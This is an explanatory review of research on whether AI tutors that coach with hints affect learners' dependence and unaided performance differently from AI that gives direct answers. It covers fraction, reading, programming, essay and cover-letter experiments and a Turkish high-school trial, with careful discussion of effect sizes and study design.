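# AI coaching versus direct answers: effects on dependence, learning and unaided performance

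## What is the difference between coaching and answering, and how is dependence measured?

In AI coaching, an AI system gives hints, questions or feedback and leaves the solution to the user. A direct answer gives the user the finished solution or text. Most chatbots can do either, but they lean toward direct answers because their makers train them to. In *Google promises to stop doing students' homework for them* (2026), Meltzer reported that Kevin McKee, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said developers train models by default to do the user's work, while students have to do the work themselves to learn.

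Whether an AI coaches people or gives them direct answers may matter little while they are using it but a good deal later, when they have to take an exam or do a job without it. Researchers have therefore begun to test what people can do alone after each kind of help, whether they have learned anything, and whether they have come to depend on the AI. Most of the evidence comes from students, though some experiments recruit adults online.

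### One fraction problem, handled twice

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave adults a series of fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6, with OpenAI's GPT-5 open in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?", copy the solution (here 5/16) and move on without thinking about fractions.

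A coaching AI might start by asking what the user would do with the bracket. Suppose the user subtracts the tops and bottoms separately and gets 6/6. The AI asks whether taking a half away from 7/8 could leave a whole. The user sees that it couldn't, and the AI suggests writing 1/2 in eighths. The user then gets 3/8, multiplies by 5/6 to get 15/48, and reduces it to 5/16. This is the same answer the AI would have given directly, but the user has also seen that their rule for subtracting fractions was wrong and had a chance to replace it.

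Plenty of help falls between a bare answer and this sort of exchange. Going roughly from more help to less:

- A full solution gives 5/16, with or without the steps.
- A worked example solves a sibling problem, say (5/6 − 1/3) × 3/4 = 3/8, and the user carries the method over.
- An explanation covers the principle, in this case why fractions need a common denominator before anyone can subtract them.
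- A hint points to the next move: write 1/2 in eighths.
- A question directs attention and supplies nothing else. What has to match before you subtract?
- Feedback waits for the user's own attempt, such as the 6/6 above, and responds to that.

Help can count as coaching as long as it doesn't fully solve the user's own problem. The boundary is not sharp, because several hints in a row can add up to a solution, and an explanation that solves the problem using the user's own numbers is a direct answer.

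### The coaching modes on offer

Four well-known products offer coaching to the public. ChatGPT's study mode replies with guiding questions, hints and quizzes instead of a finished answer (OpenAI, *Introducing study mode*, 2025). Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot, breaks a problem into steps and uses open-ended questions (Heymans, *Guided Learning in Gemini*, 2025). Claude's learning mode responds to a problem with prompts such as "How would you approach this problem?" Anthropic launched it for universities (*Introducing Claude for Education*, 2025) and later opened it to all users (Engadget, *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs*). Khanmigo, a tutor from the education nonprofit Khan Academy, guides students toward an answer without giving it to them, and its redesigned version also prompts them to explain how they got there (Khan, *Khanmigo’s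 First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*).

These modes differ in how firmly they withhold direct answers. OpenAI built study mode with system instructions, which are text the company places before the conversation, and warned at launch that the behavior would be inconsistent. Google's team found that better prompting was not enough and trained a family of models, LearnLM, for teaching. When a student asks study mode outright for the answer, it reminds them that working it out is a better way to learn, according to Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025). However, OpenAI's help page, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, says the mode sometimes gives a direct answer anyway.

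Users can also turn study mode off, although parents can schedule it for linked teen accounts and administrators of some education workspaces can require it. Google is moving further toward making coaching the default in schools. In November 2026 it brought Guided Learning to Search and to Google Classroom, its platform for schools (Phillips, *Designing responsible AI for learning*, 2026). Meltzer reported that Gemini will run in Guided Learning mode whenever it is on in Classroom. This matters for interpreting the evidence, because an experiment that locks people into coaching tests something different from a mode that students can turn off with one click.

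### Doing well with the AI, doing well without it, and learning

Assisted performance is how well people do a task while the AI is available, and unaided performance is how well they do a similar task without it. Learning is a gain in knowledge or skill that shows in unaided performance, ideally after a delay.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Two classes take the same fractions test and both average 60 out of 100. For two weeks, one class practices with an AI that gives direct answers, and the other practices without one. Then students in both classes take tests unaided.

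| Average score | Direct-answer class | No-AI class |
|---|---|---|
| Test before practice, alone | 60 | 60 |
| Practice problems | 90 (with the AI) | 66 |
| Test the day after practice, alone | 58 | 66 |
| Test three weeks later, alone | 55 | 63 |

A teacher who saw only the practice scores would think the AI a great success, since the class went from 60 to 90 with it. Without the AI, the same students scored 58 and later 55. The other class, whose practice scores looked mediocre, kept a 3-point gain after three weeks. Real results are often less stark. A class can improve on its own starting score and still end up behind a class that practiced without the AI, and researchers usually mean this shortfall when they report harm. An experiment in a Turkish high school, which Liu and colleagues cite as a forerunner of their own, found lower unaided scores after mathematics practice with GPT-4.

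If the "similar" problems in the definition repeat the practice problems, students can pass the test by remembering answers. If they differ too much, the test measures something that neither group practiced. To avoid both problems, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, had adults solve a Connect Four or Othello puzzle with an AI assistant, then face new positions alone. The new positions called for related strategy but had a different best first move.

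### Three measures of dependence

Dependence means doing worse, giving up sooner or seeking more help because of earlier AI use. Each of these effects has its own measure, and a person can show one without the others.

A deficit is a gap in unaided performance between people who had the AI and comparable people who never did. In the invented classes, it is 8 points. A deficit does not by itself show that the AI caused people to lose a skill. The direct-answer class may just have missed two weeks of practice, as it would have by copying from a friend. Lost skill and missed practice have the same effect on a student about to sit an exam, but they call for different remedies.

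Liu and colleagues used a "skip" button to measure loss of persistence, meaning giving up sooner. Wrong answers carried no penalty and pay did not depend on the score, so participants who skipped were choosing not to try. But this measures how hard people work at fractions when the result has no consequences for them. A student with a grade at stake might behave differently.

A rise in requests for help is the hardest measure of dependence to interpret. If a student asks for two hints per problem in September and five in December, the student may have become dependent, but the problems may also have become harder, or the student may have learned what the tutor is useful for. The count is informative only when the difficulty of the work stays the same or a comparison group faces the same increase in difficulty.

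None of these is the same as accepting wrong AI output, which researchers also call over-reliance. (More broadly, the term can mean using or trusting AI help more than serves one's own aims.) Someone who accepts a false answer has failed to check it, but may be able to do the task alone. Conversely, people can become dependent on a tool that is always right, arguably more easily than on one that makes mistakes. Liu and colleagues gave their AI the correct solutions, and Li and colleagues gave theirs the best next move, so that errors would not affect the results.

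### The assistance dilemma

The choice between coaching and answering is older than chatbots. In 2007, the learning researchers Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven called it the assistance dilemma in a review of experiments with Cognitive Tutors, computer programs that give students feedback and hints as they work through problems. Giving students information saves time and spares them frustration, but it can leave their learning shallow. Withholding information makes them think for themselves, but it can also leave them stuck and bored. Teachers have argued about this for decades, some favoring direct instruction and others discovery. Koedinger and Aleven took neither side. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* describes their view that the task is to find the right level of help for a given goal and a given student's knowledge.

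The best level of help is sometimes in the middle. *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma* (2020) describes a study of a chemistry tutor by McLaren and colleagues, who compared worked examples, a middle level of help, and problem solving with no tutoring. Students learned the most with the middle level. A study of one chemistry tutor can't establish the best level for every subject, but the result is evidence against the rule that less help is always better.

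Effort during practice can aid memory because a person who produces an answer has to recall what they already know and connect the new step to it. People tend to remember material they produced themselves better than material they only read, which psychologists call the generation effect. Explaining material to oneself can also help. Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 64 studies in which prompting learners to do this brought moderate gains. So a full solution can teach too, provided the student works out why each step holds, a condition that *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026) draws from research on worked examples. But a chatbot user can take the answer without working through the steps.

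Effort has no value in itself, though. A beginner who does not know how to subtract fractions can struggle for ten minutes and produce 6/6 every time. *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing* (2026) summarizes research on "fading", which supports showing learners a lot at first and then leaving more and more for them to supply. The same paper identifies a new problem with language models, which can write part of the work that a teacher or researcher will later judge. The quality of the finished work is then no longer good evidence about the person who hands it in.

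Developers now face the dilemma when they train AI tutors. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) rewards a tutor model according to how much a simulated student's score improves from a test before the dialogue to a test after it. The simulated student is a language model, so it can easily stand in for a real student in practice runs. But it retains nothing after the conversation ends, which makes it a poor substitute for studying human memory.

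Users choose how much help to ask for each time they make a request. Researchers who study help-seeking distinguish instrumental requests, in which learners ask for just enough help to carry on, from executive requests, in which they ask to have the problem or the next step done for them. For example, asking how to write 1/2 in eighths is instrumental, while typing "answer?" is executive. Li and colleagues note that executive help is correlated with poorer later learning, but the help may not be the cause. Students who are lost or uninterested probably ask for finished answers more often and would do worse anyway.

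Asking for too little help is also a problem. Researchers call it help avoidance when students don't seek help they would benefit from, and help abuse when students rely on help for problems they could solve alone. *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* observes that students overuse answers when getting help takes too little effort, and give up on getting help when it takes too much. A chatbot provides finished answers for almost no effort, and a coaching mode requires more. Only a trial can show whether students will make that extra effort or give up.

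### How to read the experiments

Students who choose to use an AI differ from those who do not, and may be keener or further behind. Random assignment lets chance decide who gets the tool, so the groups start out alike on average and a later difference between them can reasonably count as an effect of the tool.

The measured effect of a tool depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a third class in the invented example practiced with a coaching AI and scored 66 the next day, 8 points above the direct-answer class and the same as the no-AI class. Coaching would have beaten direct answers but added nothing to ordinary practice. Much of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from this choice of comparison group.

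Because tests use different scales, researchers often divide the gap between groups by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely scores spread within a group. If scores in the invented classes have an SD of 20 points, a gap of 8 points is 0.4 SD. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the average student in the direct-answer class would be at about the 34th percentile of the no-AI class. With a gap of 0.2 SD, that student would be at about the 42nd percentile.

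In the first experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who had used the AI solved 57% of the final problems alone, compared with 74% for people who never had it. The standard deviations (SDs) were 41 and 34 points, so the 17-point gap was 0.45 SD. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.22 to 0.69 SD. Having only three final problems spread individual scores widely, which makes the gap look smaller in SD units than in percentage points.

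That 0.45 is probably too high, because the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, and people with the AI could reach 3 by copying. Together with a simple attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. Random assignment had made the groups similar, but the exclusions undid this, most likely by removing weaker members from the comparison group alone. Liu and colleagues noticed the problem and ran a second experiment that screened everyone with a test before the AI appeared, which found a gap of 0.20 SD.

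School trials are further complicated because many students never open the tool. An intent-to-treat effect is the average effect of being assigned a tool, whether or not people used it. If a school gives a tutor to 1,000 students, 300 use it and gain 0.30 SD, and the other 700 gain nothing, the intent-to-treat effect is 0.09 SD. Comparing the 300 with everyone else would bring back the selection bias that random assignment removed, since those students chose to use the tutor. The intent-to-treat effect is also the number a school needs when deciding what to buy, especially for a tutor like Khanmigo, whose first version, as Khan acknowledges, relied on students to notice that they needed help and ask for it.

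A delayed test is an unaided test given days or weeks after practice to show whether a gain or loss lasts. Liu and colleagues instead took the AI away without warning and tested people right after practice, in a session that lasted about 13 minutes in the first experiment. A gap at that point could come from missed practice, or partly from brief annoyance at losing the tool. A test a week later would help distinguish these causes.

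## Does getting answers from an AI weaken what people can do alone?

Getting answers from an AI sometimes weakens what people can do alone, at least in the short run. In three experiments by Liu and colleagues, adults who had practiced with an AI did worse without it than adults who never had it. Programming students in Sydney remembered less about their own code when they had ChatGPT's help. But American undergraduates learned more about an unfamiliar topic when they could use ChatGPT, and adults wrote better cover letters alone after an AI had rewritten one for them. Researchers assigned people to groups in all of these experiments, so the results can't differ simply because keener or weaker people chose to use the AI. The differences more likely come from the tasks, the tests and the kind of practice the comparison groups got.

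### Three experiments that took the AI away

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 American adults for three experiments through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each experiment, one group practiced with GPT-5 in a sidebar and a comparison group practiced without it. Everyone then worked on three final problems alone. Two experiments used fractions and the third used reading comprehension.

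| Last three problems, alone | Solved, AI group | Solved, comparison group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment gave 354 participants 12 practice problems, ranging from one step, such as 5/6 − 1/3, to three steps. Participants with the AI in the sidebar solved more of these problems and skipped fewer than the comparison group.

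The first experiment excluded 26% of the comparison group but only 3% of the AI group. By a rough calculation, counting everyone excluded as scoring zero on the last three problems would bring both groups' averages to about 55%, eliminating the gap. That assumption is extreme, but the excluded people were probably weaker at the problems, so the experiment can't show on its own that the AI lowered anyone's performance.

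The second experiment fixed this problem. Its 667 participants solved three easy problems before the AI appeared, and the researchers kept anyone who got at least one right and passed an attention check. This removed 12% of the AI group and 13% of the comparison group. The gap shrank to 6 points, or 0.20 SD (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.36). On a three-problem test, 6 points means about one extra missed problem for every five or six people. Counting everyone excluded as scoring zero still leaves a gap of about 4 points. Among people who had solved all three easy problems, the AI group then scored 78% on the test and the comparison group scored 85%.

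The result for persistence is weaker. In the second experiment, the largest of the three, people in the AI group skipped 10% of the last problems, compared with 7% in the comparison group. This difference was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval ran from slightly less skipping in the AI group to about a quarter of a standard deviation more. The experiment therefore doesn't confirm that access to an AI made people in general give up sooner.

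Skipped problems count as unsolved, so skipping explains part of the AI group's lower solve rate, and wrong answers explain the rest. Of the problems they attempted, people in the AI group solved 71% in the first experiment and 79% in the second, while the comparison group solved 83% in both.

Missed practice could account for much of the gap between the AI group and the comparison group. Anyone who submitted a wrong answer saw the correct solution on the same screen, so people working without the AI could learn from their mistakes. People who copied correct answers from GPT-5 made few mistakes to learn from. One of the last three problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also appeared during practice. Someone in the comparison group had either solved it a few minutes earlier or seen the solution after getting it wrong, whereas someone in the AI group might have pasted in 11/20 without reading the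 question.

Liu and colleagues also gave the groups different instructions in the second experiment. They urged the comparison group to use pen and paper and take their time, and told the AI group to feel free to ask for hints, answers or solutions. Only the comparison group had a panel showing the worked solutions to the three easy problems while practicing, though everyone had already seen these solutions. The experiment therefore compared encouraged, careful practice with encouraged AI use. This is a reasonable comparison, but it probably makes ordinary practice look more effective than it is.

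In the reading experiment, 201 adults answered multiple-choice practice questions for the SAT, the American college admissions test. Each question gave two short texts on a subject such as esports or bus lanes, and most asked how the second text's author would respond to the first. Participants answered five questions with or without GPT-5, then three alone. The gap was 13 points, or 0.42 SD. Only 168 people remained after exclusions, so the interval was wide, from 0.11 to 0.73 SD.

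People don't lose the ability to read in 13 minutes, so the drop more likely reflects lower effort, or less practice with a type of question that barely changed from one item to the next. An answer given in under five seconds counted as a skip, because that is too little time to read the texts. Skips could account for up to 7 of the 13 points.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. Instant answers may lead people to expect problems to take less time, so working alone feels like more effort. People who never work alone may also not find out what they can do. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments didn't measure either of them.

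### People who took answers and people who took hints

At the end of the second fraction experiment, the researchers asked the AI group how they had used GPT-5. Most (61%) said they had mainly used it to get answers, 27% said they had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% said they had not used it. Chat records showed that most of those who said they had not used it had sent no messages.

| Group | Solved alone | Skipped |
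|---|---|---|
| Mainly took answers | 65% | 13% |
| Took hints or clarification | 76% | 5% |
| Did not use the AI | 89% | 7% |
| Comparison group | 77% | 7% |

People who took hints did about as well as the comparison group, and the whole deficit seems to be among those who took answers. But participants chose how to use the AI, so this difference may partly reflect the kind of people who chose each type of help. People who ignored the AI solved 12 points more than the comparison group (third row of the table), although both had practiced without it. The AI can hardly have caused this. More likely, people who were good at fractions, or willing to work at them, saw no need for help.

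The comparison group must also have included people like this, who raised its average. If they made up 12% of it and also scored 89%, everyone else in it scored about 75%. That alone reduces the apparent harm of taking answers from 12 points to 10. Existing differences between people who chose hints and people who chose answers could reduce it further, but we can't calculate by how much from these data.

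All four groups had scored about the same on the easy problems at the start, which supports comparing them, but those problems took one step and two of the last three took several. A person who could manage 1/2 ÷ 1/4 but dreaded (3/4 − 1/2) × (2/3 + 1/4) would have looked like everyone else at the start and had the most reason to ask for answers. Liu and colleagues say that the comparison does not necessarily show cause. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to get hints or answers.

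### Programming students and their own code

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested 59 computer science students in Sydney for a different kind of loss. The students had up to 30 minutes to do three short tasks in C, a programming language taught in first-year courses. About half could use ChatGPT, running GPT-4.5, and the others could search Google with its AI features turned off.

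Among the 55 students in the analysis, those with ChatGPT scored 89% on the code and those with Google scored 69%. All of them then answered ten open questions about the tasks without seeing their code. The ChatGPT group scored 41% and the Google group 53%. On the same quiz 48 hours later, they scored 39% and 52%. The gaps were large (0.71 and 0.77 SD) and hardly changed over the two days, so the ChatGPT group had learned less at the start rather than forgotten faster.

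For one question, students had to write down a line of code they had submitted. Right after the session, 85% of the Google group could do so accurately, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT group. Two days later, 41% of the ChatGPT group could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the Google group.

The effect on skill is less clear. The quiz mixed general programming concepts with details of the students' own solutions, and the students never had to write a new program alone. Working programmers often forget a line of code but can still write another like it. Poor recall suggests that students thought less about the code, which would probably hurt their learning, but a test of unaided programming would have measured this more directly. The students also took the same quiz twice, so their second scores may partly reflect memory of the first attempt.

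The recall scores are also hard to interpret because the groups spent different amounts of time on the tasks. Students with ChatGPT worked for 16.4 minutes on average and students with Google for 24.1. On the hardest task, the Google group took almost twice as long, and three ChatGPT users finished in under a minute. Bergh and Vassar chose not to adjust the recall scores for time, because ChatGPT itself caused the time saving. Unadjusted scores are right for a teacher who wants to know what happens when students get ChatGPT and stop when they're done. They don't show whether ChatGPT users would have remembered as much as the Google group if they had spent the extra eight minutes studying ChatGPT's code.

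The averages also combine two different ways of working. Of the 29 students in the ChatGPT group, 15 pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the solution. The other 14 wrote the code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. One student tried to use ChatGPT as a coach, asking for questions and hints instead of solutions, but the conversation kept repeating itself and the student ran out of time on the second task. This is only one case, but it suggests that asking an ordinary chatbot for coaching doesn't guarantee useful coaching.

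Not all programming experiments find a loss. Bergh and Vassar describe an earlier study of beginners learning to program in Python, in which AI help improved the students' code and made no significant difference to what they retained, either immediately or a week later.

### An ordinary chatbot and an unfamiliar topic

The best evidence that an ordinary chatbot can help people learn is *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). In this experiment, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. They knew little about these topics beforehand and got only 30% of the questions right on a first test. Half could use any AI they liked and had ChatGPT open in a browser tab, while the other half could use only traditional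 sources, such as the web and the library.

Everyone then took a five-question test alone. Students who had not had access to AI got 56.3% right, and those who had earlier had access scored 7.2 points higher (0.28 SD). A week later, the students returned and were given an unexpected second test, with ten questions and a new essay, again alone. The group without AI access got 50.0% of the questions right, and the AI group scored 3.9 points higher (0.21 SD). Both gains are less than half a question. These are intent-to-treat effects, so they include everyone given access to AI, although only about 70% used it.

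The later gain is uncertain, since its standard error gives a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 8 points. The earlier gain is more precise, but students with AI access were also more likely to break the rules during the first test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for 17% to 22% of the gain. Excluding students who admitted to it cuts the gain more sharply, from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. Neither staff nor students reported any violations during the second test, a week later, so rule-breaking is less likely to have affected that result.

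The estimates also changed between drafts. In July 2026, Contractor and Reyes reported gains of 6.7 points immediately and 5.1 points a week later, and the one-week gain was statistically significant. By October, the one-week gain was smaller and no longer significant at the usual threshold. The experiment is decent evidence against harm in this setting but only suggestive evidence of a lasting gain.

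The essay results were in the same direction. Graders rated the AI group's first essays 0.34 SD higher, as expected when ChatGPT could write some of the text. The essays its students wrote alone a week later were still 0.24 SD better, though this estimate is about as uncertain as the one for the later test score.

Most of these students did more than collect direct answers. According to the chat records, 56% of the students with AI access asked ChatGPT to explain concepts, and 29% had it draft text. The few who had ChatGPT do the work without also using it to explain things submitted much better essays on the day, by 1.5 SD, but had no advantage a week later. This fits the idea that direct answers improve the work without improving what the student can do alone, but the group was only 9% of AI users, or six or seven students. Its size also depends heavily on who labels the conversations.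 It was 32% of users in the July draft, for which a language model sorted them, and 9% in the October version, for which a research assistant did.

Contractor and Reyes also combined the results of 14 other experiments that gave students AI while they were learning and then tested them without it. The average gain was 0.19 standard deviations, with a confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.29. Some of the experiments used ordinary chatbots and others used purpose-built tutors, so the average doesn't isolate the effect of direct answers. But the gain makes it hard to argue that learning with AI generally leaves people worse off.

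### Cover letters that an AI had rewritten

*Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case of a direct answer teaching people something. Its AI tool rewrote users' cover letters and, despite the paper's title, did no coaching.

In the first writing experiment, 2,238 adults took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as keeping it short and making it easy to read. They either practiced on a poorly written cover letter, with or without the AI tool, or did not practice. Everyone then rewrote a new letter alone, with copying and pasting disabled and a bonus for good work.

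People who had practiced with the AI wrote better letters than people who had practiced alone (by 0.38 SD) or not at all (by 0.47 SD). In a second test a day later, the gaps were 0.41 and 0.46 SD. The AI group had also put in less effort, practicing for 3.7 minutes instead of 4.2 and typing about a quarter as much.

Another experiment, with 2,003 adults, added a group who saw a letter that the AI had rewritten but could not edit it or practice in any other way. They spent even less time than the people practicing with the AI and improved just as much. The benefit remained a day later in the smaller group that the researchers contacted again. Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, this is good evidence that people learned from the example and that practicing added little.

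In an experiment with 2,997 adults, people who had revised a letter with the AI tool later wrote better letters alone (by 0.20 SD) than people who had received comments and a rewritten version from an experienced editor. However, when other participants read pairs of letters and chose which applicant they would rather interview, the two groups did equally well.

The main scores came from another AI model, GPT-4o, which rated how well each letter followed the five principles. The tool had rewritten the practice letters according to those same principles, so people could raise their scores by copying the AI letter's short length and bullet points. The scores do track human judgment reasonably well, and human readers also preferred letters by people who had practiced with the AI to letters by people who had practiced alone. But the difference was modest, with chances of an interview of 54% and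 50%. Lira and colleagues showed that people can pick up a useful style from a finished example in a few minutes, but not that they become better writers in general or that the benefit continues after months of using the tool.

When the researchers described the first experiment to 150 other people, 65% wrongly ranked practicing alone above practicing with the AI. People can also overestimate how much AI helps. The Middlebury students who did not have AI thought it would have added 25.5 points to their score on the second test, more than six times the measured effect.

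### Why the results disagree

The main results look like this side by side, with a minus sign where the AI group did worse alone.

| Test | Gap soon after practice | Gap on a delayed test | Did pay depend on the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, second experiment | −0.20 SD | No delayed test | No |
| Reading | −0.42 SD | No delayed test | No |
| Recall of a programming task | −0.71 SD | −0.77 SD after two days | No |
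| Facts about a new topic | +0.28 SD | +0.21 SD after a week | Yes |
| Cover letters, against practice alone | +0.38 SD | +0.41 SD after a day | Yes |

The timing of the test does not explain the conflicting results. Both gains and losses appeared right after practice, and where researchers tested again, the direction of the effect did not change. Liu and colleagues tested people only once, so the gaps they found in fractions and reading might fade within hours. None of these experiments followed anyone for longer than about a week, so they can't show whether small losses add up over a school year.

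The shock of losing the AI is a more plausible explanation. To control for it, Liu and colleagues gave the comparison groups in the second and third experiments a sidebar of worked solutions or reading tips and then took it away, and the gaps remained. This control is only partial, because losing a sidebar is hardly the same as losing GPT-5. However, the instructions had warned the AI group that ChatGPT would be unavailable for some problems. The students at Middlebury and the cover-letter writers also went from having an AI to working without one in a single session, and they did better than their comparison groups. Removing the AI does not by itself make people do worse, though it might in the middle of a run of similar problems.

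Both studies that found gains rewarded people for doing well on the test, and neither of the studies that found losses did. With only four teams of researchers, this could easily be a coincidence, but the rewards might also help explain the results. A reward gives people a reason to keep trying once the AI is gone, which matters a great deal when the measure is how often they press "skip". It can also change how they use the AI. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn and that they would have to show what they understood, so it made sense to ask ChatGPT for explanations. People paid a flat $3.40 to solve fractions had little reason to ask for anything except the answer.

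Time spent explains only some of these results. It could account for much of the programming result, where the ChatGPT group stopped eight minutes earlier. But at Middlebury, both groups spent about 33 of their 35 minutes on the task, and the students with AI shifted some of that time from writing to reading and searching. The cover-letter writers learned more from the AI in less time, so shorter sessions don't always mean less learning. The time saving may matter more outside a lab. Contractor and Reyes point out that their students had little else to do with the time and that many students use AI to finish sooner. If students stop after ten minutes instead of 35, they can learn less per assignment even when the AI helps them learn more per minute.

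Only some of these results fit the idea that AI helps people acquire new knowledge and hurts them when they need to practice a skill they already have. The fractions results fit, since most adults have learned fractions and half forgotten them, and so do the CRISPR results, since the students mostly didn't know those facts. The cover letter results don't fit, because AI improved the participants' writing even though most had college degrees and had presumably written professional letters before. Contractor and Reyes also cite an experiment in which software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library scored substantially worse on a later test without AI, although they were acquiring new knowledge.

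Whether getting answers from an AI weakens what people can do alone seems to depend more on how useful the practice it replaced was than on whether the material was new. In the cover-letter experiment, people who had practiced alone did no better the next day than people who had not practiced at all, so those who let the AI do the work did not miss out on useful practice. With the fraction problems, people without the AI tried each one and saw the correct solution if they got it wrong. That is a good way to practice, and people who copied answers missed it.

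What people learn from a finished answer also depends on how much of the method it shows. People who have just had a lesson on short sentences and clear formatting can see both in a rewritten cover letter, but the fraction 11/20 doesn't show them how to use common denominators. Lira and colleagues make this point and doubt that their result would carry over to mathematics or programming, where the final answer often doesn't show the process. In the Turkish high school experiment, which used mathematics problems, the group whose AI gave answers had lower exam scores, which is at least consistent with that doubt.

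Showing people the method is not enough if they don't read it. In the programming experiment, ChatGPT's solutions contained every step, yet about half of the students who had ChatGPT could not accurately recall a single line of the code they had submitted. About half had also pasted in the task and accepted the solution, which they could do without reading the code. The study does not report whether these were the same students. By contrast, people in the example-only group had nothing to do except read the letter, and 95% of those who practiced with the writing tool changed something in its version before submitting it. People working on the fractions could also skip the method. GPT-5 would have laid out every step if asked, but most people said they had mainly used it to get the answer.

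## Do people do better alone after a coach than after an answer-giving AI?

In most trials that tested both, people did as well or better alone after a coaching AI than after an AI that gave direct answers. It is less certain that a coach beats having no AI. In a Turkish high school, students who had practiced with a coach avoided the drop in performance that followed direct answers, but they did no better than students who had practiced without AI. Analytics students at Chinese universities did better after coaching than after using a search engine. Among programming students in Munich, the kind of help made no measurable difference. Each of these trials gave the same task to groups with a coach, an answer-giving AI or neither, so each can compare coaching with both direct answers and ordinary practice.

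### A mathematics trial in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known of these trials. It took place in the fall of 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics.

In each session, a teacher first reviewed a topic the class had already covered and solved examples on the board. Students then worked on practice problems, put away their books and laptops, and took an exam. Each exam problem resembled one from the practice. Practice and exam scores both counted toward grades, so students had a reason to try hard on both.

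The groups differed only in the help they had during practice. The control group had course notes and a textbook. A second group also had laptops with GPT Base, a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4, much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third group had GPT Tutor, which looked the same, but the researchers had told GPT-4 to give hints and never the full solution. If a student typed "what is the answer?", GPT Base would typically give a solution, while GPT Tutor would ask what the student had tried so far.

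The researchers assigned whole classes to each group, with some adjustments to fit the school's timetable. The school fills its ordinary classes at random, so the groups should have been alike at the start. The main analysis covered 839 students and left out the honors classes, which the school does not fill at random.

The published results are relative. Practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base than in the control group and 127% higher with GPT Tutor, and exam scores were 17% lower after GPT Base. The control group's averages were low, so these percentages look more dramatic than the gaps in points. The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the figures needed to work out the scores, here out of 100 and adjusted for students' previous grades:

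| Group | Practice | Exam, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Control (notes and textbook) | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base (gave answers) | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor (gave hints) | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The GPT Base group scored 5.4 points (0.19 SD) lower on the exam than the control group, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 10 points. Each exam had about four problems, so the difference is about a fifth of a problem per exam. This gap is about as large as the one in the second fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues.

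The GPT Tutor group scored 0.4 points lower than the control group on the exam, with an interval from about 3 points lower to 2 points higher. The coach therefore removed almost all of the harm, but its users did no better than students without AI. They had scored more than twice as high as the control group in practice, but none of that advantage carried over to the exam minutes later.

The evidence that students did better after the coach than after direct answers is somewhat weaker than the headline figures. Before the trial, Bastani and colleagues registered a simpler analysis that compares the groups' average scores without adjusting for previous grades. In that analysis, the GPT Base group scored 3.5 points below the control group, a drop of about 11% instead of the headline 17%, and 2.8 points below the GPT Tutor group. The interval for the gap between the two AI groups was 0.5 to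 5.2 points, which is probably too narrow because the analysis treats every exam result as independent even though classmates share a teacher and a room. Still, the groups ranked in the same order in both analyses, and the GPT Base deficit remained when the researchers added the honors classes or adjusted for more student characteristics.

Neither AI's effect on exam scores clearly differed between students with higher and lower previous grades. Both AIs narrowed the spread of scores within classes during practice, but on the exam the spread was about the same as in the control group.

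### Was it the hints or the answer key?

GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in more than withholding answers. Teachers had also supplied it with correct solutions, a list of common mistakes and advice on how to respond to them.

One practice problem asked for the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. For GPT Base, the researchers gave GPT-4 the problem and told it to tutor the student and follow the student's instructions carefully. For GPT Tutor, they added the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, the four steps to reach it, and a warning that a student might read the slope as 2 instead of 2/3. They also told GPT-4 to ask for the student's work first, then give as little help as possible, and give more if the student was still struggling.

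The correct solutions mattered because the 2023 version of GPT-4 was unreliable on these problems. When the researchers asked GPT Base "what is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time, so students who copied its answers often copied errors. It used a wrong method in 42% of its answers and made an arithmetic mistake in 8%.

These errors explain most of the difference between the two AI groups during practice. On a problem that GPT-4 always got right, the researchers estimate that the GPT Base group would score 36 points above the control group and the GPT Tutor group 34 points above it. GPT Tutor's higher practice scores therefore seem to come from the teachers' solutions, not the coaching.

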